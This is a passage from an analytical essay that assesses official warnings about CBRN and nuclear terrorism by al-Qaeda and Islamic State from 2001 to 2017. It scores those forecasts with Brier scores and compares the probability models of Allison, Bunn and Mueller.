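The fear of WMD also didn't stop people from publishing warnings about other kinds of attack. A September 1999 Library of Congress report said that al-Qaeda suicide bombers could crash an aircraft packed with explosives into the Pentagon, the CIA's headquarters or the White House. Schmid, in an article about WMD, pointed out that terrorists didn't need a nuclear weapon to kill on a huge scale. He thought that about 50,000 people could have died if the 1993 bomb had brought down both towers of the World Trade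 Center. The Gilmore Commission, which Congress had set up to study WMD terrorism, complained in 1999 that too much federal planning assumed that preparing for the worst case would automatically cover lesser ones. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told senators in February 2001 that terrorism should be the country's top security priority.

People also missed some dangers that had nothing to do with WMD. Laqueur wrote in 1996 that hijackings had become rare, partly because a hijacked plane can't stay in the air forever and few countries would let it land. He assumed that hijackers would want to land, but the hijackers of September 11, 2001 did not.

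Hoffman's version of the charge holds up better than Silke's. By the late 1990s many people used "catastrophic terrorism" to mean CBRN terrorism, so anyone who doubted the threat of CBRN terrorism had a reason to dismiss catastrophic terrorism altogether. The 9/11 Commission said that Paul Pillar, a senior CIA counter-terrorism analyst, had done this by discounting alarms about a catastrophic threat as relating only to chemical, biological or nuclear attack. Stover thinks the commission misread Pillar, and that he was arguing against letting rare catastrophes dominate counter-terrorism. But even on that reading, the argument was about how much weight to give CBRN weapons, and it left little room for a catastrophe without them.

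## Official warnings about al-Qaeda and Islamic State, 2001 to 2017

In the 1990s most official warnings were about terrorists nobody could name. After 11 September 2001 officials had a known enemy, al-Qaeda, whose leader had declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. They also had prisoners, captured documents and intercepted conversations to work from, so their warnings should have been better. The warnings were mostly better about what al-Qaeda wanted, but officials were often badly wrong about what it could do.

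### The expected second wave

In the autumn of 2001 nearly everyone in American intelligence expected al-Qaeda to launch another, more destructive attack. *The 9/11 Anniversary* (Mueller 2016) quotes the journalist Jane Mayer, who wrote that the agencies were certain only that an "even more devastating" second wave was imminent. Roger Cressey, who worked on terrorism at the National Security Council, told her that another attack had seemed "highly probable". Mayer's book came out in 2008, so these recollections are better evidence of the mood than of the odds anyone would have given at the time.

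The fear was evidently sincere. The anthrax letters arrived in the same weeks, and Vice President Dick Cheney began travelling with a biohazard suit.

Mueller accepts that deep concern was justified in those months. He objects to the certainty, because hardly anyone considered that the attacks might have been a one-off. He compares them to Pearl Harbor and cites a military historian who says that no operation Japan planned during the war that followed succeeded. Al-Qaeda tried again with a shoe bomb on an airliner in December 2001, but Mueller says the bomb was far too small to bring the plane down.

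In 2002 intelligence officials told reporters that 2,000 to 5,000 trained al-Qaeda operatives were in the United States. Within a few years the FBI had concluded that practically none of them existed. Its director, Robert Mueller, told the Senate in February 2005 that he was still "very concerned about what we are not seeing". His concern had some basis, since the government had also failed to see the September 11 plot. But if finding nothing is also a reason for concern, no amount of searching can lower the estimate of the threat.

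A few officials were more measured. Vice Admiral Thomas Wilson, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, thought terrorists would probably stay with "proven" conventional weapons in the near term, though the threat from CBRN weapons would continue, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. His judgement has proved much more accurate than that of Vincent Cannistraro, a former head of CIA counter-terrorism operations, whom the magazine quoted as calling al-Qaeda's biological programme "very advanced".

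### The warnings of 2003

The most alarming official statements came in the first half of 2003, just before and after the invasion of Iraq. The CIA's *The Worldwide Threat in 2003* (2003) is the prepared text of George Tenet's Senate briefing on 11 February. Besides making the claim about bin Laden's biological capability, Tenet came close to forecasting an attack. He described plots against targets in the United States and the Arabian Peninsula, timed for "as early as the end of the Hajj", which was later that week. The plots could include poisons, chemicals or a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. He called the intelligence the most specific the agencies had seen.

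No such attack happened that week. In May, bombers attacked residential compounds in Riyadh with ordinary explosives. If this was one of the plots Tenet had in mind, he was right about one of the two places and about three months early. The weapon was not the kind he had warned of, but he had said only that the plots "could" involve such weapons, so that part of his warning can't be scored as right or wrong.

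Mueller quotes Tom Ridge, the secretary of homeland security, as saying in March 2003 that terrorists would attempt multiple attacks on American and allied targets if the United States went to war with Saddam Hussein. Ridge also said that al-Qaeda's planning included chemical, biological or radiological materials. The war began within days. The bombings in Riyadh and Casablanca two months later arguably fulfilled the forecast of attacks, although nobody can show that the war caused them. Outsiders can't check his claim about al-Qaeda's planning.

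The best-known warning of the year is John Negroponte's letter to the UN in April. CBS News' *U.S.: Al Qaeda WMD Risk Remains* (2003) quotes the government as seeing a "high probability" that al-Qaeda would attempt an attack "using a CBRN weapon within the next two years". A crude poison attack in any country would satisfy that wording. In Mueller's list, the "CBRN weapon" became "a nuclear or other weapon of mass destruction", which sounds much worse.

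Others repeated the warning without the word "attempt". VOA's *Report Predicts Large Terror Attack Against US in Two Years* (2003) reported a high probability that sleeper cells in the United States "will attack" with a weapon of mass destruction, though the government had not said where it expected an attack. Even Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who had led the American effort to find out what al-Qaeda possessed, later remembered the warning as one of an attack rather than an attempt. His *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010) calls the letter a high point of official concern.

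Eliza Manningham-Buller, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service, MI5, said in a London speech in June 2003 that it was "only a matter of time" before someone launched a crude CBRN attack on a major Western city (Manningham-Buller, 2003, *Countering terrorism*). She gave no deadline. She also told her audience not to become unduly alarmist, because bombs and suicide bombers remained the terrorists' most effective tools. Suicide bombers attacked London two years later.

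As part of her evidence, the head of MI5 cited the discovery of traces of ricin in Britain, but there had been no ricin. A field test during a police search in January, five months earlier, had apparently come up positive. Government scientists established within two days that the result was wrong, but a member of staff then passed the wrong result on to the police. Her claim about intent was still sound, because Kamel Bourgass and his associates had wanted to make ricin.

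A UN group repeated the error in February 2005, when it told the Security Council that associates of al-Qaeda in Britain and Jordan had come close to mounting CBRN attacks and that a successful one seemed only a matter of time. The Jordanian case was also weak. Leitenberg, an arms-control scholar, obtained the list of chemicals on the trucks that Jordanian intelligence had stopped, and found a very large quantity of explosives and very little that was toxic (*A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, 2018).

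Other officials used much the same language for another year or two. VOA's *United Nations on Al-Qaida* (2003) reported a UN committee's view that technical complexity was "the only restraint" holding al-Qaeda back. The committee meant this as a warning, but the restraint turned out to be considerable. In early 2004 Tenet saw "a heightened risk of poison attacks" and said that more than two dozen other groups were seeking CBRN weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Small Terrorist Units Now the Biggest Threat, Tenet Warns* (2004). A year later his successor, Porter Goss, gave far less detail, saying it might be only a matter of time before al-Qaeda or another group tried to use such weapons.

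### What al-Qaeda turned out to have

Al-Qaeda's nuclear effort seems to have consisted mostly of conversations. Before September 2001 bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, who had left Pakistan's nuclear programme in 1999 and then founded a relief organisation in Afghanistan. Bin Laden told him that al-Qaeda already had material for a bomb, and Mahmood sketched one. The material was very probably just radioactive waste. In November 2001 bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that he had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent.

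The meeting frightened officials because a nuclear scientist who sympathised with al-Qaeda had met its leader and nobody in Washington had known. But American forces searched the camps and found no weapon. According to CBS News, Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, said in 2002 that searches of more than 40 sites had shown "an appetite for weapons of mass destruction" but had not shown that al-Qaeda had made any. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the forces in Afghanistan, said much the same after searches of more than 110 sites.

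The anthrax effort got further. Pita and Gunaratna (2009) reconstruct it in *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* from captured documents and interviews with intelligence officers. Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, and Muhammad Atef, the group's military chief, started a chemical and biological programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. This was the initial sum for one programme, and the group later paid for travel, equipment and a laboratory, so Mueller goes too far in describing it as al-Qaeda's entire budget for weapons of mass destruction. Still, it was tiny compared with Aum Shinrikyo's wealth.

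American warnings may have given al-Qaeda the idea of seeking chemical and biological weapons. In a message of April 1999, al-Zawahiri wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". Pita and Gunaratna think he may have been referring to William Cohen, the defense secretary, who had held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 to show how little anthrax could kill half of Washington. Tenet thought the Tokyo subway attack had prompted al-Qaeda's interest instead. Al-Zawahiri seems to have believed the Americans, whereas Aum's leader had suspected a trick.

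Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme never had more than a few staff. The first scientist was Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani with a doctorate in microbiology, who travelled to Europe in 1999 to look for supplies and contacts. His letters to al-Zawahiri complained about money and admitted that he had failed to get a dangerous strain. Al-Zawahiri lost patience and dropped him in 2000. His replacement, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree from a Californian university. Sufaat had helped bomb churches in Indonesia and lent his flat to two of the September 11 hijackers. He worked on anthrax near Kandahar for some months, until the American invasion ended the work.

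How far Sufaat got is still disputed. Leitenberg says that Sufaat was unqualified and achieved nothing, and that al-Qaeda never had a strain that could cause anthrax. But Tenet writes in his memoir, in a passage reproduced in Getman's *Excerpt*, that Sufaat spent a week in the summer of 2001 briefing al-Zawahiri on his progress in isolating anthrax. A presidential commission reported in March 2005 that the programme had been further along than the intelligence agencies knew before the war in Afghanistan. The agencies had known almost nothing before the war, so this finding doesn't show that the programme was advanced. The commission also had reports that al-Qaeda had isolated a biological agent, but warned that they might be unreliable.

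Mowatt-Larssen takes the programme more seriously than Leitenberg does. But according to the Deccan Herald, he told reporters that although the work was methodical and professional, al-Qaeda had apparently not turned anthrax into a usable weapon by the time of the invasion.

Tenet's February 2003 claim is wrong on any of these accounts. He told senators that bin Laden "has" a sophisticated biological capability, and that he had told them so the year before. In 2002 he had actually said that bin Laden "was pursuing" a sophisticated research programme, which was at least arguable. By February 2003, American forces had held the laboratory for more than a year, and Malaysia and Pakistan had arrested both of its scientists in December 2001. The captured evidence was of a programme that had stopped. Al-Qaeda might have started again elsewhere, and Sufaat did approach a microbiologist in Indonesia,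 who refused to help.

The claims about intent were much more accurate. Al-Zawahiri supervised the anthrax work himself, bin Laden sought out a nuclear scientist, and both men said publicly that such weapons were legitimate. Al-Qaeda was interested despite the small budget. The mistake was to treat the leaders' interest, a few recruits and some basic equipment as a capability.

Mowatt-Larssen thinks no attack came because al-Qaeda's leaders wanted a nuclear bomb or a large biological attack and had little interest in crude poisons, which they left to local cells. His main example is a Bahraini cell's plan to release poisonous gas in the New York subway in about 2003, which al-Zawahiri called off for "something better". On this view al-Qaeda, which had already carried out a difficult attack in September 2001, chose weapons to suit its targets and wouldn't necessarily use one just because it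 was easy.

This is plausible as an account of the leaders' preferences. It also counts against many of the official warnings, since Tenet, Manningham-Buller and the UN committee had all worried about poisons, dirty bombs or crude devices. It is less alarming than Mowatt-Larssen makes it sound, because a group that turns down the weapons it could make and can't make the ones it wants is unlikely to use either soon. He admits that the absence of an attack was "at least a mild surprise" and offers other possible reasons for it, including that counter-terrorism disrupted the programmes.

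### Did al-Qaeda attempt a CBRN attack by April 2005?

The letter to the UN is the clearest forecast of the period because it named a group, a kind of weapon and a deadline. It still can't be scored with confidence, because it predicted only an attempt.

Al-Zawahiri had probably called off the New York plot before Negroponte wrote, in which case it doesn't count. The Jordanian truck bombs fall within the two years and carried some toxic chemicals. But it isn't clear that the plotters meant to poison anyone, or that their leader, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, was then part of al-Qaeda rather than an associate. The plot counts as an attempt only if scored generously, since it may have been just a large conventional bombing.

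Sources also disagree about who first put chlorine in bombs in Iraq, and when. Leitenberg dates the first of these bombs to October 2004, inside the window, but attributes them to a network of former officials of Saddam's government. He also says that American investigators had dismantled that network by June 2004, so either the date or the attribution must be wrong. Other accounts attribute the first chlorine bombs to al-Qaeda in Iraq and date its campaign to between late 2006 and mid-2007. That campaign would clearly have matched the letter's wording, but it came about 18 months too late.

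Cheney's warning of February 2009 is harder still to score. CBS News' *Cheney Warns Of New Attacks* (2009) reports that he had in mind an attempt to use a nuclear weapon or biological agent in the middle of an American city, with perhaps hundreds of thousands of deaths. The phrase "in coming years" was the reporter's. No such attempt has come to light since. Cheney's condition was that the new administration keep the old policies, and President Obama ended the coercive interrogations that Cheney was defending. No such attack followed, but that is a weak test of the condition if nobody was trying to carry one out.

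The most accurate official forecast was also one of the least dramatic. In a December 2004 forecast for the period to 2020, the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range assessments for the US government, expected terrorists to use "some readily available biological and chemical weapons". Terrorists did so repeatedly, though they used mostly chemical weapons and killed few people.

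The table counts the "certainty" of 2001 as 95 percent, and "high probability" and "expect" as 80 percent.

| Statement | Event | Deadline | Brier score on the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second wave, autumn 2001, from Mueller | Attacks on America worse than those of September | "Imminent", taken as one year | 0.90 |
| US letter to the UN, April 2003, from CBS News | Attempted CBRN attack by al-Qaeda | April 2005 | 0.04 if the Jordanian plot counts, 0.64 if not |
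| The same letter as reported by VOA | Al-Qaeda attack on the United States with a weapon of mass destruction | Mid-2005 | 0.64 |
| Manningham-Buller, June 2003 | Crude CBRN attack on a major Western city | None | Cannot be scored |
| National Intelligence Council, December 2004 | Terrorist use of readily available chemical and biological weapons | 2020 | 0.04 |
| Cheney, February 2009, from CBS News | Attempted nuclear or biological attack on an American city | None | Cannot be scored |

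### The case for war in Iraq

These warnings did the most harm when they were used to argue for invading Iraq. The Bush administration feared that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might pass them to al-Qaeda. In the February 2003 briefing, Tenet said that Iraq was sheltering senior members of al-Zarqawi's network, that the network was behind the recent poison plots in Europe, and that Iraq had trained two al-Qaeda associates in "poisons and gasses". He described the intelligence as solid.

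The London ricin case was one of those poison plots. Leitenberg judges al-Qaeda's reported biological efforts in Britain and France either spurious or trivial. American officials also said that militants were making ricin at a camp in north-eastern Iraq, but troops who overran the camp found none. Cheney repeated the claim in a televised debate in October 2004, long after the search. Iraq turned out to have no WMD stockpile to give al-Qaeda and no working alliance with the group.

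The war had other causes besides fear of WMD terrorism. Rumsfeld and others had pushed for strikes on Iraq immediately after the September attacks, before most of this intelligence existed. But the possibility that Saddam might arm terrorists made a war of choice look like self-defence, and the case for war would probably have persuaded fewer people without it. Researchers at Brown University estimate that the invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians. More than 4,400 American service members also died.

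The Iraq war also damaged the credibility of later warnings. Mowatt-Larssen complains that people took WMD terrorism for another phony threat because of Iraq, although he thinks the evidence about al-Qaeda was much better. His complaint is reasonable, since the captured letters and laboratory were real. But Tenet had presented the claims about Iraq and al-Qaeda in the same briefing, with similar confidence, and senators had no way to tell which were sound.

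### Islamic State and its predecessor

The invasion also helped to create the group that used chemical weapons most often. Al-Qaeda in Iraq formed during the insurgency and drew in some of Saddam's former officials. Its chlorine bombs of 2006 and 2007 caused alarm, and American forces killed or captured many of the people responsible. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the network, said that the explosions were killing people but "nobody is dying from chlorine". Pita and Gunaratna report that by April 2009 the group's successor, the Islamic State of Iraq, was saying publicly that its fighters were "in great need" of chemical and biological weapons.

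In 2014 the successor, now calling itself Islamic State, seized much of Iraq and Syria, and a new round of warnings began. Mueller quotes several from American senators. James Inhofe said the group was "rapidly developing a method of blowing up a major U.S. city", and Dianne Feinstein said the threat "cannot be overstated". In 2015 the Australian foreign minister, Julie Bishop, said the group had recruited "highly technically trained professionals, including from the West" to work on chemical weapons.

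European officials were usually more careful. Manuel Valls, the French prime minister, told parliament on 19 November 2015, six days after the Paris attacks, that there was a risk of chemical or biological weapons. Ben Wallace, the British security minister, warned at the start of 2017 that Islamic State aspired to a mass-casualty chemical attack in Britain. Neither gave a probability or a deadline, so their warnings can't be scored, but no such attack occurred in either country. Inhofe's statement was a claim about capability, and no evidence that has emerged since supports it.

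Islamic State had advantages that al-Qaeda never had. It commanded about 30,000 fighters, taxed more people than live in New York City and held Mosul, a large city with a university, for three years. It began using chlorine and other industrial chemicals in 2014. The next year it made sulphur mustard, a blister agent that armies used in the First World War. Leitenberg regards this as the first time a non-state group had made a chemical warfare agent since Aum made sarin more than 20 years earlier.

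Islamic State's chemical weapons were poor in quality and small in quantity. Leitenberg cites a private count of 76 alleged chemical attacks up to October 2017, 48 in Iraq and 28 in Syria. Chlorine was the agent in 28 of them and mustard in 17, and the other 31 were unspecified. These numbers may be too high, because much of the information came from the Syrian government and Islamic State, which both had reasons to exaggerate. International inspectors confirmed only a handful of the mustard attacks. Leitenberg found very few reported injuries and no reported deaths from the group's mustard. Such a count could easily miss some deaths in a war zone, but not hundreds. The group had also promised to defend Mosul with sustained chemical attacks, but never did.

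Bishop's claim about trained professionals was at best a large exaggeration. Leitenberg thinks a single French national was probably responsible for the mustard, so Bishop was right that a Westerner was involved. Leitenberg considers most of the reports about teams of scientists muddled or spurious.

The group did even less with radioactive material. It took a small amount of uranium from a university laboratory in Mosul, but Leitenberg says the uranium would have been useful only for frightening people. Two much more dangerous radioactive sources from a hospital were stored on the university's campus throughout the occupation, but the group didn't know where they were and never looked for them. When another source went missing elsewhere in Iraq, people feared that Islamic State had it, but the group never did, and the authorities recovered it.

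Islamic State's record is harder to reconcile with the warnings than al-Qaeda's. Defenders of the warnings can say that al-Qaeda lost its laboratory before it finished the work. Islamic State had territory, money and recruits, and was willing to use whatever it made, yet its chemical weapons killed far fewer people than its guns and bombs. Inspectors and private analysts also learned about the programme while it was running, so a large undetected success is less likely.

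The record is less reassuring about a chemical attack on civilians. Islamic State used its mustard in combat, in poorly suited munitions, against opponents who were mostly outdoors and often expected an attack. Aum had killed more people with a hastily made batch of sarin in a few train carriages. Islamic State also went from having no chemical agent of its own to having a bad one in about a year, while fighting several armies. Its failure is good evidence that resources alone don't produce a weapon of mass destruction quickly, but weaker evidence about what the same chemist might have done with more time and a crowded target.

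## Nuclear terrorism within a decade: Allison, Perry and the rival models of Bunn and Mueller

Officials who warned about al-Qaeda rarely gave both a deadline and a probability, but in 2004 Graham Allison and William Perry gave both for a terrorist nuclear explosion. Two years later Matthew Bunn, a Harvard colleague of Allison's, showed how to calculate such a probability from its component parts, and his worked example gave 29 percent over ten years. John Mueller did a similar calculation and found that a single attempt was tens of thousands of times less likely to succeed than Bunn's figures implied.

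### The forecasts of 2004

In his book *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison wrote, in a sentence that Mueller quotes, that America was "more likely than not" to suffer a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years "on the current path". Nicholas Kristof reported in a New York Times column in August 2004 that Perry saw an even chance of a nuclear terrorist strike within six years, but did not say where Perry expected it. Kristof also quoted Perry as saying that such an attack was preventable, "but we're not doing the things that could prevent it".

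Allison added the probability to his book late. He recalls that referees told him officials would want to know how likely an attack was now, because they respond to disasters that could happen while they are in office. Until then he had relied on an argument from the investor Warren Buffett. If the chance of an attack is 10 percent a year, an attack within 50 years is almost certain (99.5 percent). If governments cut the yearly chance to 1 percent, the chance of no attack in those 50 years is 60.5 percent. This answers critics who said Allison could not call nuclear terrorism both inevitable and preventable, but it gives no reason to think the yearly chance was ever as high as 10 percent.

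No terrorist set off a nuclear weapon in either period. Perry's Brier score is 0.25. Allison's is 0.26 if "more likely than not" means 51 percent, the probability implied by the bets he made, and 0.49 if it means 70 percent. Someone who knew nothing about terrorism and guessed 50 percent would also have scored 0.25. The two forecasts cover much the same years, so together they count as little more than one test.

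Allison's condition, "on the current path", only partly excuses his forecast. The path did change in some ways, as the United States and its partners killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders and more than a dozen countries gave up all their weapons-usable nuclear material. But at the end of 2017 Allison concluded that an equal number of setbacks had offset these changes, including North Korea's nuclear tests and the collapse of nuclear security cooperation with Russia. If he is right, the path had not become safer overall, and the forecast's score is fair. However, the break with Russia came only in 2014, when the ten years were almost over. Allison also remembered forecasting an attack "somewhere in the world", which would have been easier to fulfil than one on America, but that did not happen either.

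### Allison's reasons

Allison thought several terrorist groups wanted a nuclear bomb or might soon want one. He also thought enough nuclear material was badly guarded, especially in Russia, for one of them to get some. In his view, a capable group could then build a crude weapon, and borders were too long and porous to keep it out.

James Moore reviewed Allison's book in the Journal of Conflict Studies in 2006. He agreed that the danger called for urgent action but thought Allison had exaggerated it. Allison's list of possible perpetrators included al-Qaeda, Jemaah Islamiyah in Southeast Asia, Chechen separatists, Hezbollah, groups in Pakistan and doomsday cults that nobody was watching. Moore pointed out that in Allison's own scenarios, Hezbollah would turn to nuclear terrorism mainly to defend itself or its allies, rather than from a desire to destroy an American city at the first opportunity.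 He thought it more realistic that only al-Qaeda had the motive.

Moore was also unconvinced that there was a thriving black market. Allison had cited more than 700 attempted nuclear sales recorded by the German government in the three years after the Soviet collapse, but only 60 involved a seizure of nuclear material. By the end of 2004 the International Atomic Energy Agency had confirmed 662 trafficking incidents worldwide, of which only 18 involved material that could be used in a weapon. The material from all 18 would not have been enough for one bomb. Moore accepted that undetected cases were the greater worry.

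Allison's reasons show that an attack was possible, and perhaps more likely than most people assumed, but not why the chance was above 50 percent rather than, say, 5 percent. He called the number his best judgement and did not present it as the result of a calculation.

### Bunn's model

Bunn did present a calculation, in which a few groups make a few serious attempts. He thought this more realistic than assuming, as some earlier modellers had, that risk grows with the number of nuclear sites or the amount of material.

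In his example, two groups have some chance of success, and each has a 30 percent chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a nuclear weapon or the material for one. That comes to 0.6 attempts a year, or six in a decade. Each attempt takes one of four routes.

| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
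| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Transfer by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| All routes together | 100% | | 20% |

An attempt therefore has a 20 percent chance of obtaining a weapon or the material. Bunn then gives the group a 40 percent chance of ending up with a working weapon, and a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it. The chance that an attempt ends in a nuclear explosion is

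0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.056, or about 1 in 18.

With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 0.034,

and the risk over ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 0.29.

One line of the original misprints the 5 percent for states as 50 percent, but the result is correct.

The table below changes one input at a time and keeps Bunn's values for the rest.

| Change | Risk over ten years |
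|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Four groups instead of two | 50% |
| One group instead of two | 16% |
| Each group has a 20% chance of trying each year | 21% |
| Each group has a 10% chance of trying each year | 11% |
| Chance of a working weapon is 20% | 16% |
| Chance of a working weapon is 4% | 3% |
| No state ever helps | 28% |

The model's risk estimate depends heavily on the number of groups. It comes very close to Allison's forecast if there are four groups as capable as Bunn's two, but is 16 percent if only al-Qaeda is counted, as Moore preferred. Allison's long list of perpetrators could therefore account for much of the difference between his estimate and Bunn's.

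Help from states adds little to the risk in Bunn's model. President Bush had called rogue states the most likely source of nuclear weapons for terrorists, and this belief was part of the case for invading Iraq. Bunn thought a state would be very unlikely to hand its most powerful weapon to people it could not control, since the country attacked might trace the weapon and destroy the regime that supplied it.

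Bunn's inputs are judgements, and he invited readers to replace them with their own. The rate of attempts is the easiest to question because he discusses the evidence for it. He knew of three to six attempts in the previous fifteen years, which is a 10 to 20 percent chance per year for each of two groups. By using 30 percent, he assumed that a substantial number of attempts went undetected. Counting only the known attempts gives a ten-year risk of 11 to 21 percent. Jeffrey Lewis's guess of 18 percent falls within that range, although Lewis, writing on Arms Control Wonk (2007), called Bunn's calculation plausible.

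The chances of success are harder to check. When Bunn wrote, terrorists were not confirmed to have attacked any nuclear site to steal material, and no confirmed theft by insiders appeared to have had terrorists behind it. None of the known sellers of stolen weapons material seemed to have come close to a deal with a real buyer. Bunn conceded that his figure for the black market might look too high, but replied that the known cases may be misleading because competent thieves with real buyers are less likely to be caught.

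Bunn's model is easier to test against acquisitions than against explosions. At six attempts a decade, it implies that terrorists should have obtained a weapon or the material for one about 2.4 times in the twenty years since his article. Under the model, the chance of no acquisition in that time is about 7 percent, while the chance of no nuclear explosion is about 50 percent. Nobody has publicly reported a successful acquisition. One may have stayed secret, or the risk may have fallen after 2006. Otherwise, Bunn probably set the number of attempts or their chance of success too high.

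Bunn mainly wanted to compare policies, but his comparison contains an error. He estimated that better security at nuclear sites could cut the ten-year risk from 29 to 14 percent. He calculated that a counter-terrorism campaign that removed a fifth of the groups and made the rest 40 percent less likely to succeed would cut it to 9.4 percent. But he applied the 40 percent reduction to the yearly risk of 3.4 percent instead of the 5.6 percent chance that an attempt succeeds. The correct figure is about 15 percent, so the two policies would work about equally well.

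### Mueller's twenty obstacles

In *Atomic Obsession* (2009), Mueller called the likelihood that terrorists would build or acquire a nuclear bomb "vanishingly small". He quantified this in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010). He took the route most experts thought most likely, building a weapon from stolen material, and counted 20 obstacles that terrorists would have to overcome one after another.

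The group has to deal with criminals and corrupt insiders who may cheat or betray it, and then move the material while security forces are looking for it. It needs skilled people who are willing to risk their lives and careers and who can do exacting work for months without raising suspicion. It then has to get the weapon to the target and have reliable helpers there. All of this costs money, and every criminal involved has a reason to ask for more.

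Mueller first supposes that the group has an even chance at each obstacle, which he considers heavily biased in the terrorists' favour. The chance of getting past all 20 is then

(1/2)^20, or about 1 in 1,050,000.

If the chance at each obstacle is one in three, which he considers somewhat more realistic, the result is about 1 in 3.5 billion.

Mueller's odds of one in a million are for a single attempt, not for a year or a decade. The comparable figure in Bunn's model is 1 in 18, almost 60,000 times higher.

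The two are much closer on the individual obstacles. The table shows how the result depends on the chance of getting past each one, and gives the corresponding ten-year risk, assuming Bunn's six attempts per decade.

| Chance at each of 20 obstacles | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One in three | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 580 million |
| 50% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 175,000 |
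| 70% | 0.08% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 7% |
| 87% | 6% | 32% |
| 90% | 12% | 54% |

Bunn's estimate implies about an 87 percent chance of getting past each obstacle, and Allison's about 90 percent. Raising a capable group's chance at a typical obstacle from 50 to 90 percent raises the overall probability from one in 175,000 to better than even. No group is known to have got past most of these obstacles, so there is very little evidence about which figure is right.

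The number of obstacles is also partly a matter of choice. Splitting one task into two doesn't make it harder, but giving each half a 50 percent chance halves the estimated odds of success. With ten obstacles instead of 20, Mueller's result would be about one in a thousand. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) cites Allison's book, Bunn's model and a 2017 article by Downes and Hobbs on how useful such models are for prediction. It also cites a 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein of how estimates of failure depend on the way a problem is laid out. This effect could distort both Mueller's estimate, which divides an attempt into 20 steps, and Bunn's, which divides it into three.

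### Able groups and second chances

Mueller's multiplication is right only if a group that has got past all the earlier obstacles still has a 50 percent chance at the next one. That chance probably rises along the way, because a group that has overcome ten obstacles is likely to be unusually capable. Suppose that 99 groups in 100 have a 50 percent chance at every obstacle and the other one has a 90 percent chance. The average chance at the first obstacle is 50.4 percent, almost exactly Mueller's figure. But a group picked at random has about a 1 in 820 chance of getting past all 20, more than a thousand times better than Mueller's odds, and nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that it is the more capable group.

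Retries make a similar difference. If a group can try each step twice, its chance of completing a step rises from 50 to 75 percent, and its chance of completing all 20 rises to about 1 in 315. With three tries per step, the chance of completing all 20 is about 1 in 14, which is higher than Bunn's 1 in 18.

A group won't get a second try at every step, though, because it can repeat a failed experiment but may not survive an informer or a police raid. Aum Shinrikyo carried on after many technical failures but was frightened by a few arrests. Many of Mueller's obstacles involve betrayal or detection, so allowing a group three tries at every one would be too generous.

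Experts also disagree about how hard it is to build a bomb. Mueller cites Christoph Wirz and Emmanuel Egger, two physicists at a Swiss government laboratory, who concluded that the task "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group". Stephen Younger, a former head of nuclear weapons research at Los Alamos, called it "farfetched at best" that a terrorist group working in isolation could build one. Bunn cites a 1977 US government study's assessment that a small group could build one if it had the material. *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism* (2011), which Bunn co-wrote, calls it plausible that a technically sophisticated group could make, deliver and detonate a crude bomb if it obtained enough material.

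The sceptical physicists give good reason to doubt Bunn's 40 percent chance of building a working weapon, but their doubts don't justify an overall risk close to one in a million. With Bunn's other values unchanged, the chance of building a weapon would have to fall to about 1 in 150,000 to produce a risk that low. A cut to 10 percent seems a more reasonable response, and it gives a ten-year risk of about 3 to 5 percent when combined with the known rate of attempts. This estimate is also a judgement, but it is easier to defend than either Allison's forecast or Mueller's odds.

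None of these calculations fully accounts for how terrorists respond to their chances of success. Bunn expected groups to try more often when success looked likely, while Mueller expected them to look at the obstacles and give up. If either is right, anything that makes success less likely also reduces the number of attempts, so the total risk falls faster than it would if attempts stayed constant. In one example, Bunn allowed for this by assuming, again as a guess, that better security would also reduce attempts by a fifth.

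### Later statements by Allison and Bunn

Allison has not retracted his forecast. At the end of 2017 he renewed it, putting the chance of an attack at 51 percent or higher for the decade that ended in 2024. Because only seven years of that decade were left, the new forecast implied a risk of about 9.7 percent a year, compared with 6.9 percent for the 2004 forecast. Its Brier score is also 0.26 if he meant exactly 51 percent.

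Allison's explanation changed more than his estimate did. Analysts had usually asked whether terrorists had the motive, means and opportunity to attack. Allison now added organisational capability, which he thought had been the terrorists' main weakness. He described them as mostly "technically challenged" and doubted that analysts, himself included, understood why there had been no attack on the scale of September 2001. His point about capability is close to Mueller's argument that many groups want to do terrible things but few can carry out a long and difficult project. This weakness should have lowered Allison's estimate, unless he had already allowed for it in 2004.

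Allison also admitted that he "may have slipped from analysis to advocacy" on a subject he felt passionate about. He wrote that it didn't really matter whether the chance was 51 percent or 15 percent, because an attack would be devastating and the measures to prevent it were cheap. That is a fair argument for prevention, but it makes the 51 percent look less like a careful estimate.

Bunn continued to warn of the danger but relied less on his 29 percent estimate. In *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2008) told a Senate committee that nuclear security in Russia and the rest of the former Soviet Union had improved dramatically in 15 years, though he still counted the region among the places with the highest risk of theft. CBS News later quoted him as saying "even a 1 percent chance over the next 10 years is a huge risk". In 2021 he published the article "Twenty Years After 9/11, Terrorists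 Could Still Go Nuclear".

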